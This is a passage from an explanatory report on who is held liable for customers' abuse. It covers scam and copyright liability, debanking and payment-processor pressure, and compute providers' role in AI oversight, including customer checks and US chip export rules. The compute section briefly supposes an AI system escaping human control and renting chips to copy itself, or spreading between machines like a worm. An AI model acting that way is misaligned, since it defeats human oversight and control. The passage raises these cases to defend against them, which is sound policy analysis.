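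Since December 2024, Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework has made phone companies, as well as banks, liable for some phishing losses. It covers frauds in which someone steals a customer's login details and makes payments without permission. The bank pays the whole loss if it failed in any of its listed duties, such as sending immediate payment alerts. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to block fraudulent text messages as required, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

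The Singaporean framework is a form of negligence rule, while the British rule is closer to strict liability. A bank in Singapore knows exactly what it has to do but gains little under the framework from inventing a better way to stop fraud, whereas a British bank saves money whenever it prevents a fraud, by any method. Unlike the Singaporean framework, the British rule also covers people who approved the payment themselves.

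Australia is extending duties to more kinds of company. The Australian Treasury (2026) announced in May that banks, telecoms companies and major digital platforms would be the first sectors covered by its Scams Prevention Framework. From March 31, 2027, they will have to take reasonable steps against scams, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Developing the Scams Prevention Framework*. Refunds won't be automatic. The security company Netcraft notes that the law provides for civil penalties, lets victims sue and has a single body, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, handle complaints.

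Someone will have to decide who pays when a fraud involves a fake advertisement, a text message and a bank transfer, and all three companies could have done more. *AFCA-TIO agreement puts cross-sector scam liability in focus* (Libatique, 2026) reports that Australia's financial complaints authority and its telecoms ombudsman reached an agreement in September that could affect how such losses are divided. The agreement has produced no results yet, but Australia can already punish banks under older laws. *Australia's world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* (Financier Worldwide) reports that one bank had to pay a penalty of A$35 million for failing to protect customers from scams.

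In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed on a mix of these approaches. Banks would have to refund customers tricked by criminals posing as their bank. An online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it would have to repay the bank. Banks and victims would therefore have a reason to report such content quickly.

### Immunity with conditions

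Rules that make companies liable for content they know about can also discourage them from checking for it. In the 1990s, one American court compared an online service that didn't check its users' posts to a bookshop, which is hard to sue for what its books say. Another court treated a service that removed offensive posts as a publisher, which is easier to sue. Companies could therefore reduce their legal risk by checking nothing. Congress responded in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which largely protects online services from liability for their users' posts whether or not they remove any.

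Congress took a different approach to copyright. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives online companies immunity, called a "safe harbour", if they meet certain conditions. One condition is a reasonable policy of closing the accounts of customers who repeatedly infringe copyright. Companies don't have to meet the conditions, but those that don't can't use this defence if someone sues them.

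Cox Communications, a large American ISP, lost the defence because its policy was inadequate. Sony and other music companies sued Cox in 2018 over songs its customers had shared illegally, relying on more than 163,000 notices of infringement. Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) describes their argument that Cox kept repeat infringers for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who didn't pay. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion.

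An appeals court ruled that Cox hadn't profited directly from its customers' piracy, because they paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. But it agreed that Cox had contributed to the infringement by continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing.

### What the Supreme Court decided

On March 25, 2026, the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a company contributes to infringement only if it intends the infringement. To prove intent, copyright owners must show either that the company encouraged people to infringe or that it designed its service for that purpose. Cox did neither. Internet access has many lawful uses, and knowing that some customers will misuse it isn't enough to establish intent.

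Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox wasn't liable but objected to limiting liability to these two situations. She thought earlier decisions had left room for other grounds, such as aiding and abetting. She also argued that ISPs would now have little reason to meet the conditions of the safe harbour. The majority replied that the safe harbour is only a defence and doesn't create liability.

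The majority's point is about what the law says, but Sotomayor seems right about incentives. In the earlier example, immunity leads an ISP to contact customers only if lawsuits would otherwise cost it more than 8.75 per infection. If the risk of a lawsuit is close to zero, immunity is worth almost nothing and the ISP won't spend 10 to get it. Closing a paying customer's account also costs the ISP more than contacting an infected one, because it loses the subscription.

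Weaker incentives aren't necessarily bad, because closing accounts can harm people who did nothing wrong. The Justice Department, which supported Cox, warned that liability could leave many such users without internet access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court rules internet providers are not liable for illegal piracy*. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, accuse the Supreme Court majority of misdescribing earlier cases and distorting the ordinary meaning of "intent".

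The decision does not refute the economic case for making ISPs responsible, because the Court asked what Cox intended, while Lichtman and Posner ask who could prevent the harm most cheaply. Cox could disconnect customers, since it did so when they failed to pay.

Lichtman and Posner were also much less certain about copyright than about viruses. They noted that people disagreed about how far copyright should extend, whereas almost everyone wanted fewer viruses. Piracy made people more willing to pay for fast internet connections, so an ISP had even less reason of its own to stop piracy than to stop infections.

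*Cox* is a ruling on copyright and doesn't settle who should pay for a botnet or a fraudulent bank transfer. But the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue other companies whose users infringe copyright, including online marketplaces and AI companies. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that when Congress wants to make one party liable for another's infringement, it usually says so in the law. Congress could still do that, or make some of the safe harbour's conditions compulsory. It would then have to decide how much evidence an ISP needs before it disconnects a household.

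## What goes wrong when intermediaries police their customers?

A firm that has to judge its customers can mistakenly accept an abusive customer or reject an honest one. Laws that make intermediaries responsible for abuse usually punish only the first mistake. A bank that wrongly closes an honest customer's account loses little more than the profit on that account, so it has good reason to refuse anyone who looks suspicious.

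### Eleven thousand suspects

Suppose a payment company has a million customers, of whom 0.1% are abusive. It runs a test that catches 99% of the abusive customers and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Abusive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,010 | 989,020 |

Only about 9% of the flagged customers are abusive (990 of 10,980). The test classifies about 99% of each group correctly, but there are so many honest customers that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber all the abusers.

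Catching every abuser would barely change the 9% share of flagged customers who are actually abusive. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to about 50%. The share also depends on how many customers are abusive. At some registrars, more than half of new domain names end up on blocklists. If half the customers are abusive, the original test is correct for 99% of the customers it flags.

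Suppose each customer brings the company $20 of profit a year, and each abusive customer causes $1,000 of harm, which the company has to pay for. A flagged customer then costs the company about $90 in expected penalties. Dropping all 10,980 saves $990,000 in penalties and gives up about $220,000 in profit, so the company drops them. But if losing the account costs an honest customer $100, the honest customers together lose $999,000, more than the $990,000 of harm prevented.

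The company could check each flagged customer by hand. Even if each check cost $30 and was always right, checking them all would cost about $329,000 and save only $200,000 of profit from honest customers. If the company also had to pay $100 for each honest customer it refused, the same $329,000 of checks would save it about $1.2 million. A penalty for wrongful refusal can therefore make a company check customers more carefully without making it more tolerant of abuse.

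Anti-money-laundering rules required banks near the southwestern border of the United States to monitor accounts more intensively, according to a government report cited in the Cato Institute's *Understanding Debanking*. The costs and risks eventually led banks there to close accounts and whole branches.

### WikiLeaks, 2010

In December 2010, soon after WikiLeaks began publishing confidential US diplomatic cables, Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Bank of America and Western Union stopped processing donations to it. According to WikiLeaks' figures, reported by the Associated Press (2011), monthly donations fell by at least 93%, from an average of more than €100,000 in 2010 to between €6,000 and €7,000 in 2011. Donations might have fallen somewhat anyway as public attention faded. In October 2011, WikiLeaks suspended publishing in order to raise money.

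Mastercard justified cutting off WikiLeaks by citing its rule against customers who engage in or facilitate illegal acts, Emirates 24/7 reported at the time. WikiLeaks complained that the payment blockade was "outside of any accountable, public process", in a statement that The Blaze (2011) quoted. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which supports WikiLeaks' right to publish, says US officials pressed companies to cut WikiLeaks off although no court had ruled that it had broken the law. WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose defence secrets, more than 13 years after the payments stopped.

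Donors could still send a bank transfer or mail cash. Most evidently didn't, just as few people who wanted cheap pills would bother to pay without a card. WikiLeaks also struggled to find another way to take cards. In July 2011, its payment provider, DataCell, began accepting donations through the Icelandic company Valitor without telling Valitor whom they were for. Valitor stopped them almost immediately, according to International Business Times' *WikiLeaks loses Icelandic financial lifeline*. DataCell sued, and in 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Valitor to restore the service. By then, the Freedom of the Press Foundation was collecting donations for WikiLeaks.

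### Operation Choke Point

In November 2012, lawyers at the US Justice Department proposed fighting consumer fraud through banks. Fraudulent merchants used payment processors to take money from their victims' accounts, and the processors needed banks. The department called the plan Operation Choke Point and issued 60 subpoenas (orders to hand over evidence) between February and August 2013, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point* (2015).

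Many banks responded by dropping payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. *The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (2014), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority staff, reproduces some of the banks' letters. Fifth Third Bank told customers that the whole industry was outside its "risk tolerance", and Bank of Hawaii cited the rising cost of servicing such accounts, but neither accused the customer of wrongdoing.

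The committee's staff objected that the subpoenas didn't need a judge's approval and relied on a 1989 law meant to protect banks from fraud. A Justice Department memo admitted that the banks under investigation had suffered no actual losses. Another acknowledged that banks might have dropped legitimate lenders, but said it should be up to those lenders to prove their legitimacy to the banks. In the invented example, 9,990 honest customers would have to prove their innocence to a company that has nothing to gain from considering their case.

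The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many US banks, had made matters worse in 2011 by publishing a list of high-risk merchants that put coin dealers and gun shops alongside Ponzi schemes. Some of the department's subpoenas included FDIC guidance of this kind. The House Oversight Committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) Involvement in 'Operation Choke Point'* (2014) found that officials had discussed how to make sure bankers would "get the message". The FDIC later withdrew the list, and its acting general counsel said banks had "misinterpreted" it, according to American Banker's *FDIC Withdraws Alleged Hit List of High-Risk Merchants*.

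In July 2015, the Justice Department's internal ethics office cleared the department's lawyers of putting improper pressure on lawful businesses. According to its letter, described in American Banker's *Choke Point Lawyers Treated Lenders Properly*, some lawyers disapproved of online payday lending, but the few subpoenas on the subject were based on evidence of fraud. The courts that had considered the question had also agreed that the 1989 law could apply when a bank increased its own risk by helping a fraud, even if the bank lost no money.

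The FDIC's inspector general reviewed 23 banks and found that the agency's part in Choke Point had been "inconsequential". There was no evidence that the FDIC had used the list to target banks, or that it had pressed them to refuse any merchants on the list other than payday lenders. But some bankers thought the FDIC disapproved of the listed merchants, and its staff had sometimes used informal persuasion, or "moral suasion", to discourage banks from serving payday lenders.

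These findings conflict less than the politicians' accounts suggest. Even if the department aimed only at fraud, the banks could have dropped whole industries because that was cheaper than finding out which lenders were honest.

*Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2024) used confidential Federal Reserve data to measure what happened to the businesses' loans. The data covered more than 5,600 affected firms, according to the University of Rochester. Banks that the department had targeted reduced their lending to these firms and ended some relationships. Most of the firms replaced the credit at other banks on similar terms, and their investment and performance didn't change.

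Displacement again limited the harm, this time to mostly lawful businesses, but it also suggests that pressing only some banks is a poor way to stop anyone. The study is about loans, however, and a shop that loses its checking account or card payments may find them harder to replace. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Operation Choke Point Terminated* (2017) reports that the department ended Choke Point in August 2017 and promised not to repeat it.

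### Adult games on Steam and itch.io

The next dispute began on July 11, 2025, when Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and three other payment companies. The group asked them to stop serving platforms that hosted games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse, 404 Media reports. Four days later, Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, banned "certain kinds of adult content". Its new rule requires games to meet the standards of payment processors, card networks and banks.

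On July 23, itch.io, a smaller marketplace for independent games, hid every adult game from its search and browsing pages without warning their creators. In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io explains why it went further than Steam. Steam approves each game before it goes on sale, so it could pick out the ones that broke the rules. Anyone can publish on itch.io, which had over two million pages and couldn't rely on creators to label them accurately, so it hid all the adult games first and checked them later. It also says that it was too small to have much power to "push back", and that losing PayPal would have stopped it from paying many creators, including those who had never made an adult game.

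Mastercard denied responsibility in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), which says it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allows all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that it had heard from processors and their banks, not from Mastercard directly, and that they had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to Mastercard's brand. Both accounts may well be true. Card networks discipline banks, which discipline processors, and each has a reason to interpret the rules more strictly than the one above it. A game creator at the end of that chain has nobody to appeal to, because each company can say another made the decision.

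GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025) reports that itch.io was listing free adult games again by August 1. Paid games were to return more slowly while itch.io looked for payment processors willing to handle them. Customers kept access to games they had already bought.

### Sexual images made with AI

Payment companies have used the same power against a harm that far more people want stopped. Civitai is a website for sharing AI models that generate images, and some of its users made sexual images of real people without their consent. In May 2025, Civitai's card processor dropped the site over its adult content. Civitai then banned all models designed to reproduce a real person's likeness, and said that the payment companies it hoped to use next required the ban.

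The ban took effect quickly, but users had already started copying the models. By July, more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models. People who had downloaded a model could also keep using it on their own computers. The ban probably made the models harder for newcomers to find, but its effect on the number of images people made is unknown.

Payment pressure may work better against "nudify" websites, which charge customers to turn a photograph into a fake nude. These customers pay for convenience, and many would probably not install an AI model themselves. In August 2025, 47 US attorneys general asked the main payment companies to stop serving sellers of such tools. Their target was much narrower than Choke Point's list of industries, and many states have made sharing such images a crime. But the method was similar, since officials asked payment companies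 to drop businesses that no court had ruled against.

### A right to a bank account?

American politicians have tried to stop banks from wrongly refusing customers. Donald Trump's administration issued a rule on fair access to banking in the last weeks of his first term, but the Biden administration put it on hold, according to Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025). On August 7, 2025, Trump signed a broader executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025). It directs regulators to look for banks that restrict services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business that the banks disfavour for political reasons, and to punish any that have broken the law.

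The order also directed regulators to stop using "reputation risk", the idea that a bank could suffer because the public dislikes its customers. The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, made this a binding rule in April 2026. The OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) bars both agencies from criticising a bank on those grounds or encouraging it to close an account because of the customer's beliefs or protected speech. The agencies said reputation risk had not helped them predict bank failures, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026).

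The rule restrains regulators but doesn't require banks to serve anyone. It would have prevented the FDIC's letters about payday lenders, some of which cited reputation risk. It would not have helped itch.io, which campaigners and payment companies pressured. Nor would it have helped WikiLeaks, if the pressure came from parts of the government other than the regulators.

In October 2026, the OCC reported that all nine of the largest banks it supervises had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that "may have led" to refusals because of customers' beliefs or lawful business (*OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies*, 2026). Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, called this "irrefutable evidence" that banks had discriminated against customers.

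The policies alone can't prove that. The OCC's preliminary findings, published in December 2025, describe banks that wouldn't finance Arctic drilling or new coal plants, or that required senior staff to approve business with gun makers, private prisons and adult entertainment. One bank restricted activities that were "not illegal" but "contrary to [the bank's] values". These policies did restrict lawful businesses, but declining to finance a coal mine is different from closing a miner's checking account, and requiring extra review doesn't show how many customers a bank turned away.

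Banking experts who spoke to Compliance Week for *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026) saw political motives in the report and said reputation risk was real. *Amid debanking drama, banks try to say 'no', safely* (Thiruchelvam, 2026) calls turning a customer away a basic tool of risk management. Banks are now under pressure not to refuse customers, but they can still be fined for serving a money launderer. In the invented example, a penalty for wrongful refusal made the company check its customers properly, but only because everyone could tell afterwards who had been honest. If a bank can't predict which refusals a regulator will call political, it may keep customers it has good reason to suspect.

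### Pressure without a judge, closure without a reason

When a government prosecutes a business, it has to present evidence, and the business can answer it. Officials who privately pressure the business's bank can achieve the same effect without presenting evidence or giving the business a chance to respond. The bank has little reason to resist for the sake of one customer, and the customer may never learn that an official was involved. The FDIC didn't keep central records of its letters to banks about payday lenders' payments, so its inspector general couldn't determine how many it had sent. The Cato Institute concludes from public evidence that government pressure causes most account closures of this kind. That evidence is bound to be incomplete, because the law keeps many communications between banks and the government secret.

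Secrecy makes it hard for customers to appeal when a bank closes their account. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government but may not tell the customer about the report. Regulators allow banks to explain a closure as long as they don't reveal any such report. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, wants to make explanations compulsory. The Cato Institute wants to repeal the confidentiality laws, which would help honest customers but also warn criminals that someone was watching them.

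Monitoring affects even customers who are never refused service. In the invented example, the company examined a million people's payments to find 990 abusers. Such searches can also extend to legal activity. The 2025 executive order alleges that the government had suggested flagging customers who shopped at certain outdoor stores or wrote "Trump" or "MAGA" in a payment message. ISPs that quarantined infected customers avoided most of this problem because they acted on outside reports and didn't have to read anyone's traffic.

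### Which safeguards have worked?

Supporters of intermediary action reply that good procedures can prevent most of these harms. One procedure is to limit the duty to act to a narrow category of abuse. ICANN's contracts do this for domain names, so a registrar doesn't have to judge whether a forum is hateful or a pharmacy is legal. But this leaves much harmful material outside the rule.

Platforms have an incentive to remove too much even when a law covers only a narrow category of content. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers only intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law penalises platforms that fail to remove such images but protects those that remove a lawful image in good faith, and it gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal.

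The quarantine studies are the best test so far of notice and appeal. They found that letting customers release themselves did little harm the first time they were quarantined. A bank can't give a suspected fraudster the same freedom, because the fraudster would use the extra time to move the money.

Britain now requires payment firms to give most customers 90 days' notice and a specific reason before closing an account, with exceptions for suspected crime. The rule applies only to contracts made since April 28, 2026, so it will take time to reach most customers. After Operation Choke Point, the FDIC required its staff to document any recommendation that a bank close a deposit account, and barred them from relying on reputation risk alone. Its inspector general thought it was too early to tell whether this would work, and noted that the policy didn't explicitly cover loans and other products.

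A table of each bank's closed accounts, appeals and reversals, similar to Britain's fraud rankings, would at least make over-refusal visible and let regulators compare banks, though the fraud rankings had little influence. The table would need to include reversals, because a bank that closes few accounts may be careful or may not be looking for fraud.

Courts offer the strongest protection, but they are slow, and their orders don't always bind the company that cut off the customer. In 2015, Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard about Backpage, a site that carried advertisements for prostitution, and both cut it off. A federal appeals court ruled that Dart had violated Backpage's right to free speech and ordered him to stop, but it didn't require the card networks to take Backpage back. DataCell won an order against the payment company itself, but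 that took almost two years.

A phishing site can do most of its damage within hours, so waiting for a judge would protect almost no one. Waiting is easier to justify for a publisher, a lender or a forum such as Kiwi Farms, where people disagree about whether the activity is lawful and losing service can silence or bankrupt someone. Courts can also act faster when the government prepares the case, as it did when it obtained a warrant to seize Xinbi's Telegram channels.

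## What role are cloud and compute providers being given in governing AI?

Training one of the largest AI models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and many developers rent them from compute providers. Researchers have proposed that these providers find out who their largest customers are, keep records of what those customers do and refuse service to any who break the rules. The US government has also given compute providers a role, but mainly to keep Chinese companies from using American chips.

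### Who owns the chips?

Egan and Heim (2023) note in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the computing power (compute) used to train AI models had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, much faster than chips had become cheaper. Most developers therefore found it impractical to build their own data centres.

Chips are also easier to control than the other things a developer needs. Code and training data are easy to copy, but a chip is a physical object, and a company that rents it out by the hour knows how long each customer has used it. The most powerful models generally need the most compute, so a regulator concerned only with those models could ignore nearly all of a provider's customers.

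A few companies dominate the rental market. Synergy Research Group, a market research company, estimated in late 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google received over 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure. That spending includes ordinary websites and databases, so the share is only a rough guide to who rents out AI chips.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that about 75% of the computing performance of the AI chips in its data was in the United States in March 2025 and 15% was in China. Companies owned about 80%, and governments and universities most of the rest. But the data covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners may have been less willing to reveal what they had.

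Google and Meta, among the biggest owners of chips, train AI models in their own data centres, so no outside provider can check on them. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that a company supplying compute to itself should have the same duties as an outside provider. Google's cloud division would then keep records on Google's AI researchers, which is closer to self-reporting than to supervision by an independent firm.

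### Know your customer

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules have long required banks to verify their customers' identities. American cloud companies had no such duty when Egan and Heim wrote their paper, even for customers who rented the most advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government introduce one for customers who use enough compute to develop a leading AI model.

Egan and Heim would define "enough" as a total number of computer operations, which a provider can estimate from its bills. Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a figure the US government adopted later in 2023. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If it averages 40% of that during training, it performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, so a customer would reach the threshold after about 70 million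 chip-hours. That would take about a month with 100,000 chips, or nearly ten months with 10,000.

The bill shows the chip-hours but not how fast the chips ran. If they had somehow run at full speed, the same 70 million chip-hours would have produced 2.5 times as many operations. A provider could assume full speed, but it would then count some customers as above the threshold when they were below it.

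A developer could also avoid the threshold by buying 20 million chip-hours from each of four providers, since each would see only a quarter of the total. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to work with each other and with the government to prevent evasion. They also ask the government to explain how competitors can share information for this purpose without breaking antitrust law.

Providers would have to collect information about customers above the compute threshold, look for signs of fraud, keep records and report any customer who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and regularly review the threshold, because better training methods let developers achieve more with the same compute. The department would also need foreign governments to adopt similar rules, or customers could go to providers in other countries.

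One purpose was to warn the government early about new AI capabilities. If a little-known company suddenly rented 50,000 chips, officials could ask about the work before it was finished. Another was to identify customers who might misuse powerful AI. In a footnote, Egan and Heim also suggest that the checks should ensure every customer is a legitimate legal entity, so that an AI system that had escaped human control couldn't rent chips to copy itself.

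Egan and Heim also wanted to close a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still use the same chips through the cloud. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned this. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban because it would take business from American cloud companies and encourage China to rely on its own technology or find other suppliers.

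One proposal would let most Chinese customers rent chips but deny large amounts of compute to organisations on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. Once a chip has left the country, the US government can't take it back or easily control its use. A cloud provider can limit how much compute a customer uses and end access at any time. This is a good argument for renting chips rather than selling them, as long as the provider knows who the customer is and is willing to act.

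### Four jobs for a compute provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* describes four roles, each of which requires more of the provider than keeping its machines running:

| Role | What the provider would do | What it already has |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect AI models and data from theft and attack | Control over the buildings, machines and networks |
| Record keeper | Record who used how much compute, and when | Customer accounts, bills and usage data |
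| Verifier | Check customers' identities and some of what they report about their work | Payment details and technical data on how the chips are being used |
| Enforcer | Restrict or end access for customers who break the rules | The ability to suspend an account |

As a securer, the provider would mainly protect its customers. It would guard the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can use the model without paying to train it. It would also defend against attacks that could shut down an AI model that many other services depend on. Neither task requires the provider to know much about what the customer is doing, and it has a commercial reason to do both well.

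Records of compute use could draw partly on data that providers already collect for billing, marketing and planning. Governments could use these records to see how much compute each industry or region receives, to investigate who was behind a harmful AI system after an incident, or to compare them with what developers report about their own training. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as separate from keeping the records, so a law could require a provider to store information but hand it over only under certain conditions.

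A verifier would check whether the customer had described its work truthfully. For example, a developer might say it was using 20,000 chips to run a finished model for the public when it was training a new one. In training, the chips usually work on the same task for weeks and constantly exchange results. Answering the public's questions involves many separate requests, and their number changes with demand. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably distinguish the two from such patterns without reading the customer's code, although a customer might try to disguise the patterns.

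The provider might establish this way that a customer was training a model and had used 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but not whether the training data included instructions for making a virus, or whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities. To check those things today, it would need access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which protects data even from the owner of the machine, could eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

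Enforcement depends on the other roles, because a provider that doesn't know what its customers are doing can't tell whom to cut off. Heim and colleagues' examples include refusing to run an unlicensed AI model and disabling a system that spreads from machine to machine like a computer worm. The first would require a law making developers get a licence, which the United States doesn't have. The second is similar to an ISP quarantining an infected computer, although disconnecting a widely used AI model would affect far more people than disconnecting one household.

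Private companies already do similar work for governments in other industries. Heim and colleagues point to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to let some people board.

### The customer checks that stalled

The US government had started to develop customer checks for a narrower purpose, to counter foreign hackers who were renting American servers for their attacks. In January 2021, an executive order directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, on AI, added a duty to report foreign customers who trained powerful models, and introduced the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

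In January 2024, the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. It would have required cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, contact details, source of payment and IP addresses, and to make sure their foreign resellers did the same. Cloud companies would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

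Heim and colleagues welcomed the proposal as a start on record keeping, but wanted the government to include American customers above the threshold. Being based in the United States doesn't make a developer's model safer. The proposal covered only foreign customers partly because it grew out of a policy against foreign hackers.

The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order remained in force, so the department could still have required the identity checks without the reports.

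In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that would have covered domestic customers as well as foreign ones. Whenever a customer used enough compute to train one of the most powerful models, the operator of the chips would have had to identify the customer, assess what it was doing, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down its access promptly. These duties would have given operators versions of the record keeper, verifier and enforcer roles. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

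### Chips that China couldn't buy but could rent

The gap that Egan and Heim had identified in the US export controls remained. The controls covered chips as goods, and a customer in Shanghai who rented a chip in Singapore received no goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had advised in 2009 that they didn't apply to cloud computing services. It repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

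Chinese companies took advantage of this by renting chips abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to 황 (2026), in *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*. Other companies owned the chips and rented them out. Alibaba and ByteDance would have needed a licence to have the chips shipped to their own foreign subsidiaries, as guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed in May.

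In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control remote access much as it controls exports. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, when BIS acted under its existing powers. The Act could apply to a Chinese company that rented chips in Virginia, which BIS's new rule would not cover unless someone exported the chips or moved them within a foreign country.

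BIS had also begun to write customer checks into export licences. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, the Chinese recipient in some AI chip sales must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent people who couldn't lawfully receive the chips from using them remotely. A company in China therefore has to check customers on behalf of the US government, and BIS can withhold further licences if the company does this badly.

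### The rule of November 2026, step by step

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, which means it applies while the public comments on it. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as another of Trump's executive orders requires.

The rule concerns companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a country under a US arms embargo. There are 24 such countries, including China, and the rule adds Macau. A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting compute through a subsidiary in Ireland.

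To see who needs a licence, suppose a data centre company in Spain orders 2,000 H100 chips from an American seller and plans to rent 1,000 of them to an AI developer in Shanghai.

The duty to apply for a licence falls first on whoever exports the chips, sends them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. The American seller must therefore apply before it ships the chips to Spain, while the developer in Shanghai doesn't apply for anything.

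The seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use the chips. Under the export regulations, a company has knowledge if it is aware that something is highly probable. Officials can infer this awareness if the company ignored facts it had or deliberately avoided learning more. If the Spanish company had told the seller that its biggest customer was in Shanghai, the seller couldn't protect itself by not asking for the customer's name. BIS expects sellers and data centres to investigate their customers' ownership thoroughly, including indirect ownership.

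A licence is needed only if the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to such companies. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip performs twice as many operations a second on them. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s. The Shanghai customer's 1,000 chips come to 15.8 million TPP, so the seller needs a licence.

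**Linked data centres.** The Spanish company could put 500 of the chips in Madrid and 500 in Barcelona, but that wouldn't help if the two sites work as one, for instance by sharing computing tasks and copying data. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to check whether the rule would count the sites together. This matters more as AI systems spread across data centres. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes groups of over 100,000 chips that have outgrown single data centres, and the equipment that companies are developing to connect sites in different regions.

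Suppose the Shanghai developer rents only 700 chips at first. That is 11.1 million TPP, so the Spanish company doesn't need a licence. If the developer asks for another 100 chips a year later, the total rises to 12.6 million, and the company must obtain a licence before providing them. This makes the compute provider responsible even for chips that were exported lawfully.

A data centre that already provided more than the threshold before the rule was published has 90 days from November 19 to obtain a licence, which makes the deadline February 17, 2027. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily retrieve the chips, but it can threaten to stop the data centre from getting new ones. That threat would be serious for a company that has to replace its chips every few years to stay competitive, but weaker for one planning to leave the business.

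BIS will decide each application individually, so the rule isn't a complete ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show people. A data centre may still have to find out whether a customer that says it is recommending videos is in fact training a chatbot on the same chips. Heim and colleagues assigned this kind of checking to the verifier.

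Chinese companies seem to have expected something like this. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) describes a Reuters story, based on three unnamed people, that companies were trying to reserve chips abroad before the United States tightened its rules. Any contracts they signed will be of limited use above the threshold, because existing services also need a licence after the 90 days.

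### Five countries and the cost of breaking the rule

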